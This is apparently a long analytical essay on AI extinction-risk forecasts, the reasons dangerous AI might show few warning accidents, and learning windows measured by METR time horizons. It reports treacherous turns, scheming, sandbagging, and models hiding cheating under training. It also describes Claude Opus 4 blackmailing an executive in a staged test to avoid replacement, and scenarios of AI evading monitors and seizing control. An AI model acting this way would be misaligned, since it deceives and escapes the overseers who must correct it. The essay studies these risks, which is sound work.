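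If people's opinions followed that curve and a poll offered four answers, about 34% would choose "below 1%", 19% "1% to 10%", 17% "10% to 50%" and 31% "above 50%". The poll would have two peaks although the curve has one, because each middle range covers only a little over two units of log-odds, while the outer ranges extend without limit.

Equal ranges don't remove the problem. If the poll offered ten ranges of ten percentage points each, 52% of people would fall in the lowest and 17% in the highest, with at most 7% in any range between. Whether opinion has one peak or two therefore depends partly on the scale. The same four percentages could come from one broad group or two separate camps, and a pollster would need many more answer ranges, especially below 1%, to tell which.

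Even a perfect poll that asked each person for a single estimate would miss how uncertain each person is. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP), found that about half of the variation in LEAP forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from the experts' own uncertainty.

### What would change people's minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 who were sceptical. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives the median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 as 20% among the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. FRI chose people who disagreed, so the gap is not evidence that opinion in general has two peaks.

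The two groups looked for events before 2030 that would change their estimates. One of the strongest candidates was whether METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar evaluator would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would worry more if an evaluator found this, and the concerned would worry less if none did. But the researchers calculated that learning the answer to one of the best questions would narrow the gap between the groups by only about one percentage point out of twenty.

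That sounds tiny, partly because large changes in small probabilities can look small in percentage points. If a sceptic's estimate rose tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.2%, the gap would also narrow by about one point, but in log-odds the sceptic would have moved more than 40% of the way to the concerned group's estimate. An event could therefore change a sceptic's view considerably and still leave the two sides disagreeing strongly about what to do.

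Part of the disagreement was about timing. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that the sceptics gave a median 30% chance, and the concerned a median 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next 1,000 years.

Participants in the 2022 tournament hardly changed their minds either, despite prizes for persuading others. Its most and least worried forecasters agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators but disagreed about extinction, so the next few years may reveal little about which side is right.

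### Accuracy, samples and wording

No forecaster has a track record on extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 short-range questions resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that people who were more accurate on such questions did not give systematically higher or lower estimates of existential risk. Short-range accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% to the experts' 3%.

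The samples are also small or self-selected. Only about 30 AI experts gave the tournament's AI forecasts. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of all the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction risk unusually seriously.

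AI Impacts surveys many more people, but most don't respond. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which AI Impacts published in September 2026, reports the results of a survey from December 2024. About a tenth of those contacted responded, according to SMARTmania's Czech news report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. The mean probability they gave for extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment was 18%, and the median was 10%. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined an invitation to AI Impacts' 2023 survey because he thought many of its questions took the existential-risk perspective for granted. If others refused for the same reason, the results would overstate researchers' concern.

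The newer median of 10% may reflect the question's wording rather than greater worry among researchers. In 2023, AI Impacts asked about extinction or a similar outcome in four ways, and its *FAQ* gives the median as about 5% for three of them and 10% for the fourth.

Members of the public are far more sensitive to wording. When FRI asked them about extinction in odds instead of percentages, their estimates were about a million times lower. The odds version gave examples of very rare events, which may have prompted low answers, but the percentage version may equally have prompted high ones, because people seldom see percentages below 1%. Wording probably affects experts and superforecasters less. But if the superforecasters' extinction figure were ten times too high, their ratio of one in six would become one in 56, about the same as their ratio for nuclear war.

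## Why a dangerous system might cause few visible accidents

If AI could kill a tenth of humanity, we might expect it to kill smaller numbers of people first, and more often. Those who think a disaster on that scale could happen with few smaller ones before it need to explain why dangerous systems would cause so little visible harm beforehand. Writers on AI risk have proposed several explanations, and researchers have begun to test parts of them on real models.

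### The treacherous turn

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom imagined an AI system with a goal its developers would not want it to pursue. The system understands its situation well enough to know that they would retrain it or switch it off if they found out. It behaves well because that keeps it running and earns it more access. In what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, the system keeps the same goal but turns on its developers once its chance of winning is high enough.

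A system that waits for a good opportunity needs a goal worth waiting for, awareness that people are watching, a fairly accurate sense of its chances, and enough consistency that none of its copies acts too early. Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, doubts that many systems would have such distant goals. A system that cares mostly about winning its current chess game has no reason to spend years gathering resources. People seldom plan a century ahead either, so developers have limited commercial reason to train AI to do so. A system with short-term goals might still cheat or steal, but it would have less reason to wait until it could do so undetected.

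If a treacherous model recognised every test, testing its behaviour would not reveal its treachery. Someone who gave a new model a 20% chance of being treacherous, and then saw it behave well in 1,000 tests, should still give it a 20% chance, because a trustworthy model would behave the same way. But if a treacherous model would fail to recognise one test in a hundred, and misbehave in it, its chance of producing 1,000 clean results would be about 1 in 23,000. The estimate should then fall from 20% to about 1 in 90,000. This assumes that the model's mistakes are independent. A model that recognises one test will probably recognise others like it, so a thousand similar tests may provide little more evidence than one.

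### Training against what people can see

A system might also learn to hide its misbehaviour without planning to. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, describes how this could happen in Cold Takes' *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*. In his story, customer-service chatbots give false information or insult people. Their developers penalise bad answers in training, complaints become rarer, and some people conclude that the market has taken care of safety. Later, far more capable systems fake data to make their new algorithms look better, or steal money when asked for a profitable trading strategy. The developers respond the same way, and incidents become rarer again. But the systems have learned to avoid only the thefts that people would eventually discover.

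Karnofsky calls this the Lance Armstrong problem, after the cyclist who seemed unusually clean while he ran a sophisticated operation to hide his drug use. A company would see fewer incidents whether its model had become honest or just careful not to get caught. In the story, one character has a chart showing incidents becoming rarer as the systems become more powerful, and he extends the line almost to zero.

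The King Lear problem would remain even if a model were honest in every test. Lear had to guess how his daughters would treat him once he had given up his throne, but he could observe them only while he still had it. Developers likewise see how a model behaves while they can correct it, and have no safe way to find out how it would behave if they couldn't. Karnofsky adds that present systems may be too limited to show the behaviour that matters, and that nobody has experience of systems far more capable than humans.

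An incident count could make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves 1,000 times a month and its developer can detect 900 of these cases. Training then removes 99% of the misbehaviour the developer can detect and none of the rest. Recorded cases fall by 99%, from 900 to nine, while the true number falls by 89%, from 1,000 to 109. That is a large improvement if every case does about the same harm. But if the most dangerous cases were among the hidden 100, training has prevented none of them, and the low count may persuade the developer to give the model more access.

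Soares and Yudkowsky think weak systems would show little of the danger even if they hid nothing. In the online supplement to If Anyone Builds It, they argue that an AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, just as primates a tenth of the way to becoming human did not travel a tenth of the way to the moon. They also expect people to get used to the weak signs that do appear. If people shrug when a model tries to escape in a contrived laboratory test, a slightly more competent attempt won't get much attention either.

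But partial ability often does produce partial results, as when an incompetent burglar gets into the house but sets off the alarm. If taking over the world is like burglary, people should catch many failed attempts by less capable systems before they face a capable one, whereas if it is like a moon landing, they will see no partial takeovers first.

### Earning trust during a boom

A system that behaves well because it is waiting for a chance to do harm does the same useful work as a trustworthy one. Customers pay for it, investors fund its maker, and managers who have seen it do well give it harder jobs. The economy could therefore boom while the danger grew, and each decision to give the system more authority would look reasonable given its record.

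The American military's Maven Smart System, which combines sensor data with AI to help choose targets, shows how trust in an AI system can grow. Nobody suggests that Maven is hiding anything. According to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, development began in 2017 and an estimated 80,000 US personnel now use the system. Image recognition made targeting ten times as fast, and language models made it another five times as fast. Some operators were sceptical or even hostile at first, but they reportedly came to accept the system as they used it and because the work had to be done so quickly. Commanders who depend on that speed can't easily give it up.

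Grace expects distrust to slow this process. People don't understand AI systems well enough to be sure what they will do, so an employer may prefer a person with good software to an autonomous system that is only slightly better. Distrust would matter less if the autonomous system were much better, or if a competitor had already adopted it.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional forecast about a company called OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of its research. It has two endings, and most of the small failures happen before the story splits.

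An early model, Agent-1, flatters its users and, in a few staged demonstrations, hides evidence that it has failed at a task. OpenBrain trains it to follow a written list of goals and rules. The worst behaviour disappears from everyday use, but the researchers can't tell whether the model is committed to honesty or has learned to be honest only about things they can check. A later model, Agent-3, sometimes fabricates data, though training makes this rarer too. The researchers test Agent-3 with honeypots, staged situations in which it seems to be unwatched, and adjust it whenever they dislike what it does. By then it is clever enough to guess that some of these situations are staged. It ends up honest where researchers can easily check its answers, but elsewhere it often says what people want to hear.

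The patches share a weakness in that training rewards whatever looks right to the people or programs doing the checking. Meanwhile, the stock market rises 30% in 2026, and in 2027 the White House responds to public hostility towards AI partly by pointing to a historic boom in share prices. OpenBrain's managers start to rely on Agent-3 for strategic advice because its advice on short-term decisions has been good.

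Agent-4, which arrives in September 2027, is better at AI research than any human and willing to scheme against the company. Agent-3 is supposed to supervise it but can't follow its reasoning. People still find evidence against Agent-4. Knowt's *AI 2027*, a set of study notes on the scenario, lists signs of deception and deliberate underperformance, a leak to the New York Times, and a committee that votes six to four to continue. In the race ending, Agent-4 then makes its successor, Agent-5, loyal to itself. American and Chinese systems negotiate a peace that really serves the systems' own goals. Robots take over most of the economy, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

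The disaster in this story comes with a warning, and the committee would have slowed down if two members had voted the other way. In the other ending it does slow down, and OpenBrain discovers what Agent-4 has been doing and shuts it down. The race ending goes wrong mainly because the committee responds badly to the evidence, and a frightening public accident a year earlier might have changed the vote. Judging by the incidents of 2026, real AI agents have also been less discreet than the fictional ones.

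### Christiano's story of good reports

Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) also ends in disaster, but without a treacherous turn. AI systems run factories, manage investments and design weapons, and people judge them by results because they can no longer follow the details. There are some early accidents. A financial adviser puts its client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. A factory colludes with its auditors to fake excellent earnings. In a war game, drones let the enemy capture a city as long as the drones can corrupt the city's communications to make everything there look fine.

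People repair these faults competently. They penalise an adviser if a fraud comes to light later, train factories on corrected audits, and watch the city by satellite and through hundreds of cameras. Later, when people face the threat of robbery and kidnapping by drones whose owners nobody can trace, new rules and surveillance make someone responsible for each attack, and such crimes stay rare. People live in beautiful new homes and are healthier and happier in every way they can measure.

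But the systems have learned to make sure that nobody reports any trouble. This amounts to preventing trouble only while people can check the reports for themselves. Machines gradually come to build the sensors, the communications network and most of the factories, and inspectors who take a factory apart can't work out what its components are for. People train AI watchdogs to warn them, but a watchdog can always produce a frightening story, and nobody can tell which stories are true. Finally, the systems seize the sensors and data centres and stop or kill anyone who might interfere, while the reports show nothing wrong.

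The learning process works almost perfectly here, up to the spread of each repair. But each repair makes the reports more reliable about ordinary fraud, which gives people less reason to look beyond them. A sceptic might ask why no AI inspector would expose the plot for a reward. The story only works if the evidence is too complicated for people to understand, which is a strong assumption.

Christiano deliberately made alignment harder, society more competent and the outcome worse in this story than he expected, so he doesn't present it as the most likely future. He thinks it would be much less frightening if the changes happened much more slowly, because people would have time to solve the problems. He also considers a version with treacherous systems, where failure would probably come somewhat earlier and adding more sensors would help much less.

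### What tests of real models have found

Current models have some of the abilities that these stories assume. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 transcripts came from tests and which came from real use. Given a random test and a random real case, the best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. Guessing would score 50%, and people scored 92%. A treacherous model would need to do much better than Gemini did, but newer models may well do so. The experiment also measured only whether models could recognise a test when asked, not whether they would behave differently as a result.

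An Anthropic experiment from June 2025 suggests that models sometimes behave better when they believe they are being tested. The company's Claude Opus 4 read fictional emails showing that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers asked it to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested. Anthropic had designed the story to leave the model few other ways to avoid replacement, so neither figure estimates how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use. The researchers also didn't choose which conclusion the model reached in each run, so something else about the runs may explain part of the gap.

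In September 2025, OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research reported that they had trained two models to reason, before acting, about rules against covert actions such as lying or secretly underperforming. The rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4% in one model and from 8.7% to 0.3% in the other. But the trained models remarked more often that they might be in a test, and when the researchers removed these remarks from a model's reasoning, covert actions became more common. So the improvement is probably partly real and partly a response to being tested.

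Another OpenAI experiment from 2025 is clearer evidence that training can hide misbehaviour. Bowen Baker and colleagues studied a model that cheated on programming tasks and often wrote in its reasoning that it intended to. When they penalised it for writing this, it kept cheating but learned not to mention it. The model didn't need a long-term plan to learn this, because training still rewarded cheating but now penalised admitting it. Baker and colleagues advised developers not to penalise a model's reasoning in this way, so that the reasoning would remain useful for catching misconduct.

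By 2026, models' ability to recognize tests was interfering with safety checks. The International AI Safety Report found in February that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. In January, Apollo Research had tested early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and seen no flagrant misconduct, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo didn't consider the results much evidence either way.

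Researchers can partly get around a model's ability to recognise tests. When Anthropic tested an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, it suppressed internal activity that it associated with recognising a test. Some misbehaviour became more common, though the model still compared well with its predecessors. This method helps with the Lance Armstrong problem but hardly helps with the King Lear problem, because a model that believes a situation is real may still know that it has no chance of taking power.

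None of these experiments found a model pursuing a secret long-term goal. A model can recognise an artificial situation because its training data included a lot of writing about AI tests, and it may behave better in one simply because it has learned what testers want. But the results undermine the inference that a model which behaves well in tests will behave equally well elsewhere.

### Clumsy, hurried and numerous systems

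Many people expect dangerous systems to reveal themselves. AI abilities are uneven. A model might be better than any human at finding software flaws and still badly misjudge how generals or police would react to it. It would have to estimate its chance of defeating humanity without ever having tried. Grace points out that, besides intelligence, power comes from money, allies, legal rights and a reputation for honesty. AI systems may have little of any of these, and a system that overlooked this could attempt a takeover and fail.

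If there are many such systems, the first attempt will come from one that greatly underestimates how much preparation it needs. Suppose 1,000 systems each need ten years of preparation to have a good chance of winning. Their estimates of this time are correct on average, with a standard deviation of two years. The lowest estimate will typically be about three and a half years, so the first attempt will come far too early. With ten systems, the lowest estimate will be about seven years, and with three, a little over eight.

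The calculation assumes that the systems make independent mistakes. Copies of one model would tend to make the same mistake, so a million copies might provide only one independent estimate. Having more developers would therefore help more than having more copies. *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind it. In a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two competitors are only a month behind. That creates more independent chances of a premature attempt, but far fewer than a thousand.

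Large numbers of copies do make secrets harder to keep. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has 300,000 copies. If each had one chance in 100,000 per day of doing something revealing, people could expect about three revealing events a day. Somebody would still have to notice them and take them seriously. According to *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, an event leads to effective action only if, among other things, it happens early enough, suddenly and unexpectedly, and people blame AI for it. A long series of escapes, each slightly worse than the last, might not be sudden or unexpected.

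A model might also act too soon because it expects its developer to retrain or replace it. Suppose it has a 2% chance of success now and would have a 60% chance in two years, but retraining might change its goals before then. If its goals have less than a one in 30 chance of surviving, acting now gives it the better chance. If they have a one in ten chance, waiting gives it a 6% chance of success, three times what it has now. A hurried attempt is therefore likely only if the model is almost certain it will lose its goals or already has a fairly good chance of success. It could also wait if it expected to shape its successor, as Agent-4 does, or thought its successor would have much the same goals.

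Developers' own tests could remove the systems most likely to provide a public warning. Suppose that 90 of 100 models with dangerous aims are clumsy and 10 are careful, and that tests before release catch 95% of the clumsy ones and 10% of the careful ones. Four or five clumsy models and nine careful ones get through. The public faces far fewer dangerous models, but two thirds of them are now careful, compared with a tenth before. If developers publish the details of the 86 or so models they caught, others can learn from them without any public harm. But if they quietly retrain those models, people outside the company may never learn what went wrong.

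### When safety work delays the fall

If small failures are useful, preventing them could do harm. *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?*, a philosophy paper by Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, illustrates this with a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks a bystander for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk won't prevent the fall, but it will help her climb high enough that the fall could kill her, so the bystander should refuse.

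The argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures increase the power we should expect AI to have when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

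It follows that people shouldn't provide AI safety. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, since the argument seems sound but almost nobody accepts its conclusion, and they discuss several possible solutions.

One response is to deny that failure is certain. Suppose an early failure would kill 10,000 people and a later one 10 million. If safety measures replace the early failure with some chance of the later one, they save lives on average only if that chance is less than 0.1%. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can become that reliable, because it depends on fallible people and devices, and the last small improvements are the hardest to make. Doing damage doesn't require such precision. Even if AI helped with safety as much as it added to the danger, the balance would fluctuate, and one bad period might be enough to cause the later failure.

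This calculation's main weakness seems to be that it counts only the first failure. After an accident, AI developers still have the model, the chips and the methods, so a larger failure could follow whether or not anyone prevented the small one. Preventing the early failure saves 10,000 people. Whether it also makes the later failure less likely depends on whether the safety work would reduce that risk more than the shock of an early disaster would. If the work would reduce it by 20 percentage points and the shock by ten, the work is well worth doing. The case against safety work therefore depends on an optimistic view of how much people learn from disasters.

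Cappelen and colleagues consider a similar objection. A terrorist plans to destroy a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first attack will be the larger one on the town, but you should obviously still save it. They reply that with AI nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen anyway, and that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. That is fair, but the argument then depends on a question about evidence that the four premises can't settle.

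They also accept that the argument doesn't apply to some measures. Handles fixed to the rock make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she slips. Limits on what an AI agent can access are like handles, because they reduce the damage even from a failure nobody foresaw. Training a chatbot not to embarrass its maker is more like chalk, since it makes the product easier to sell and may leave hidden faults in place. Many measures are a bit of both. Cappelen and colleagues warn that AI that seems safe will attract more funding and so may become dangerous sooner.

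### Losing control without an accident

People might also lose control of AI without any accident or treacherous system. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments, businesses and cultures serve people partly because they need them. A state that relies on its citizens for taxes and soldiers has a reason to keep them reasonably content, and a company has to attract workers. If AI systems do the work, generate the tax revenue and fight the wars, those incentives weaken, even if every system does what its owner asks.

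Competition makes it hard to resist handing work and decisions to AI. A manager who makes every decision personally may lose business to a rival who delegates to AI, and a country that protects human jobs may fall behind one that doesn't. When people lose influence in one area, they also lose it in others. For example, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to shape the laws that might have protected those workers.

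People could hand decisions over to AI systems too steadily for anyone to notice a turning point. If they handed over a tenth of their remaining decisions every year, after 20 years they would be making only about 12% of the decisions they make now. This would count as a takeover once people could no longer reverse it, but there would be no accident to investigate. Repairs after ordinary accidents might even speed up the handover, because people delegate more readily to reliable systems.

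There are reasons to doubt it would go so far. Grace notes that the proceeds of AI work would probably go to the systems' human owners, and that AI systems have no legal rights or positions of power unless people grant them. This is more reassuring for the owners than for everyone else. Obedient AI systems could warn people about the trend and help them oppose it, which treacherous ones would not do. Slow change also leaves time for elections, strikes and new laws.

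But people have to use that time while they still have influence. In Christiano's story, for a long while after they stop understanding the automated economy, they could still shut it down, and many are frightened enough to consider it. They keep going because life is improving and they expect to become militarily irrelevant if they stop and China doesn't.

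## How many lessons fit in before the danger point

The people in Christiano's story had time to change course and didn't use it. How much time real developers get depends partly on how fast AI improves. They can learn about a takeover only from systems that are capable enough to fail in a relevant way but too weak for the failure to be final. The learning window is the period between these two levels of capability. Dividing its length by the fix cycle gives roughly the number of successive lessons that fit in.

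### A worked example

The evaluator METR measures AI capability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Suppose, for illustration, that the window opens when this horizon reaches 16 hours and closes when it reaches 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. That is a 125-fold increase, or about seven doublings. Suppose also that the fix cycle is six months.

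If the horizon doubles every seven months, the window lasts about 49 months and holds about eight fix cycles. The window holds fewer than five cycles if the horizon doubles every four months, and between three and four if it doubles every 89 days. The last column of the table uses a much slower fix cycle of 20 months, about as long as NASA took to fly astronauts again after the Apollo 1 fire.

| Doubling time | Length of window | Six-month fix cycles | 20-month fix cycles |
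|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 49 months | 8.1 | 2.4 |
| 4 months | 28 months | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| 89 days | 20 months | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 months | 14 months | 2.3 | 0.7 |

Developers can repair many faults at once, so even three cycles might include hundreds of repairs. But some faults appear only after an earlier repair, as with the second blackout in Arnold and Toner's story about the electricity company, and these must wait for the next cycle. Others appear too late to fix within the window. If the window is 20 months and a fix cycle takes six, that includes any fault that first appears in the last six months, or 30% of the window.

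Nobody knows where the danger point is. If it were at 500 hours instead of 2,000, the window would be two doublings shorter, and at four months per doubling there would be time for about three cycles instead of nearly five. Kokotajlo's doubts about warning shots amount to a belief that the window for the most frightening failures is very short.

### What the measurements show

In January, METR (2026) newly estimated from 228 tasks that the horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Almost all the data behind these figures fall below the window in the example. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this set of tasks. People had timed only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, and the other ratings were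 estimates. The tasks are also self-contained, mostly about software, and easy to score automatically, so a model with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do a day of someone's job.

It is therefore hard to tell how close a model is to the window. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra discusses an estimate that puts Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At the low end, the model would be more than one and a half doublings short of the window, and at the high end it would be two doublings inside it. At four months per doubling, that difference is longer than two fix cycles. In March, METR (2026) corrected an error, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, but that is only about a third of a doubling.

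The doubling time is more certain than the horizon itself. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. No variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%, though a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But some doublings may be harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Leading models passed through the easier range around 2024, so future doublings may take longer than 89 days.

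METR has since tried to measure longer tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse where success depended on judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

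AI also succeeds less often on real work than on benchmarks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates that AI completes research tasks of about 16 minutes with 80% reliability at OpenAI, and of about nine minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If real research is the better measure, the window may open about five doublings later than the benchmarks suggest, or 20 months later at four months per doubling. Naam also finds that the 80% horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict.

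Progress looks faster at lower reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in March and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so within seven months they were better at the longer tasks than they had been at tasks half as long. A system can give a warning by trying something and failing, but it would probably need high reliability to take over a country. If reliability improves slowly, there will be more time to learn from failures than the 50% horizon suggests.

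### Whether the doubling time will shrink

The table assumes a constant doubling time. AI that helps build better AI could shorten it, and people call the extreme case recursive self-improvement. Suppose the first of the seven doublings takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The window then lasts 21 months instead of 28. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, the window lasts only eight months, enough for one fix cycle. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and the first case is a version of gradual takeoff, while the second is a version of sudden takeoff.

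The strongest recent evidence of acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes their finding that a combined benchmark score for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of this acceleration to help from AI. If the same speed-up cut the doubling time from four months to about two, the window would hold only two fix cycles.

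Outsiders can't check much of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its researchers found most informative. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. According to The Indian Express, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average. But the company's measured progress only doubled. Either the employees overestimated the benefit, or much of the research process doesn't speed up when they work faster.

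AI may also shorten the fix cycle, but mostly the engineering part. Suppose engineers spend two of the six months finding and testing a repair, and firms take the other four to adopt it. If AI halves the engineering time, the cycle falls to five months. If it also halves the window, from 28 months to 14, the number of cycles that fit still falls from 4.6 to 2.8. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that faster rounds of development leave less time to check each new model before it helps build the next one.

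Some people who once expected a fairly long takeoff have changed their minds. Christiano had argued against Yudkowsky that people could learn a lot before the critical try. But according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano said after METR's report that AI might take over within six to 12 months, and he called for a pause. That timescale would leave time for one or two fix cycles. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes such short timescales as an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover, most of whom think the extreme risks are more likely a few years away.

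### Why a gradual takeoff might not be enough

People who expect a gradual takeoff often argue that no single release would have to be perfect, because developers can release a flawed system, see what goes wrong and correct the next one, as they did after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. One critic of Yudkowsky compares AI with genetically engineered humans. Each generation might be slightly cleverer and stronger than the last and gradually fill more of the powerful jobs, but no one would ever build "the superhuman" that takes over the world. The critic expects control to pass to AI systems just as gradually, with time to correct each step.

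Yudkowsky's defenders reply that there will still be a first time when a group of AI systems is too strong for people to stop. People would learn something from the earlier systems, but about an easier problem. A gradual change also gives people time to become dependent on AI. If pensions and tax revenues come to rely on AI companies, slowing down will cost more each year, even if the accidents get worse.

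Another writer on AI safety has argued that a decade or two of steadily worse accidents could still end in an irreversible one if developers can't coordinate. If each fix took six months, ten years would allow 20 rounds of repair. But if a repair delays each new model by a month, a developer who skips it gains a month on rivals who don't. Even if each of five developers had a 90% chance of adopting the repair, all five would adopt it only 59% of the time. One holdout may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and further accidents won't help if everyone already understands the fault. American railroads, for example, have known for half a century how aviation's confidential reporting works, but they are still arguing over the terms of their own system.

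Extra time can change this if people use it to pass laws, set up inspections or agree on common limits. A sceptic in the same discussion doubted that even a slow takeoff would last a decade, and expected people to dismiss the early failures as ordinary product faults. The sceptic also expected later systems to be careful enough not to fail visibly. Both sides seem partly right, because a gradual takeoff makes repairs possible but gives no developer a reason to accept a costly one.

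### When every problem arrives at once

Marius Hobbhahn's *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025) describes a future with many small accidents and little effective response. Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, presents it as his median scenario for how a catastrophe would happen, not as the future he most expects. In it, developers can control AI well enough to make it extremely useful, but they don't know how to control superintelligence. They take between six months and three years to get from extremely useful AI to superintelligence, which is enough time for one to six cycles in the earlier example.

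AI agents make mistakes throughout this period, including some that kill people. They also deceive their users and try to switch off safeguards that get in their way. Developers usually catch this behavior, and each time they judge that the benefits of continued use clearly exceed the harm. Hobbhahn agrees, because the current systems are good for society overall. The danger comes from the next systems, but no accident with the current ones is bad enough to stop developers from building the next ones.

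Meanwhile, several other dangers grow. Countries may go to war over who is ahead in AI, and a malicious group may use AI to create a pandemic. A company or country may become too powerful for anyone to restrain, or an AI system may escape everyone's control. At least three developers are within six months of each other, so none feels able to stop. Each blames the others, and governments have no plan.

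This makes the estimated number of lessons look too high. If the same senior officials had to deal with the five dangers one at a time, even six cycles would allow only about one lesson for each. Governments and firms can work on several problems at once, but a measure against one danger can make another worse. Hobbhahn therefore recommends concentrating on work that can reduce risk within a year.

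His scenario depends on several bad assumptions, including weak regulation and companies that almost never pause voluntarily. That last assumption fits poorly with the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026. The scenario also doesn't explain why the dangers would stay survivable until they all became critical. If one became serious a year before the others, the response to it might help with the rest.

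### Acemoglu and Lensman on waiting to adopt

If the window is short, people might want to use AI less until they understand it better, or use it more to find its faults sooner. Two economic models give different answers. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model a new technology that is more productive than the old one and improves faster. Nobody knows at the start whether it is dangerous. If it is, a disaster will reveal this at an unpredictable time that doesn't depend on how many people use the technology. The disaster damages the sectors using the technology at that time, and some of them can't go back to the old one.

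A simplified example shows why waiting can pay. Suppose an industry would gain $1 billion a year by adopting the technology. There is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and if so, a 10% chance each year that the disaster arrives. An industry using it at that point has a 50% chance of being stuck with damage worth $5 billion a year, after subtracting any benefits. Gains and damages both grow by 1% a year, and people discount future money by 5% a year, so permanent damage is worth $5 billion/(0.05 − 0.01), or $125 billion. The expected cost of a year's use is therefore

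0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × $125 billion = $1.25 billion.

At a 20% probability that the technology is dangerous, the expected cost is more than the $1 billion gain, so the industry should wait. Each year without a disaster lowers that probability. After a little under three such years, it falls to 16%, the expected cost falls to $1 billion, and the industry can adopt. Industries where a disaster would do less damage should adopt sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman find that adoption should be gradual and should usually speed up over time.

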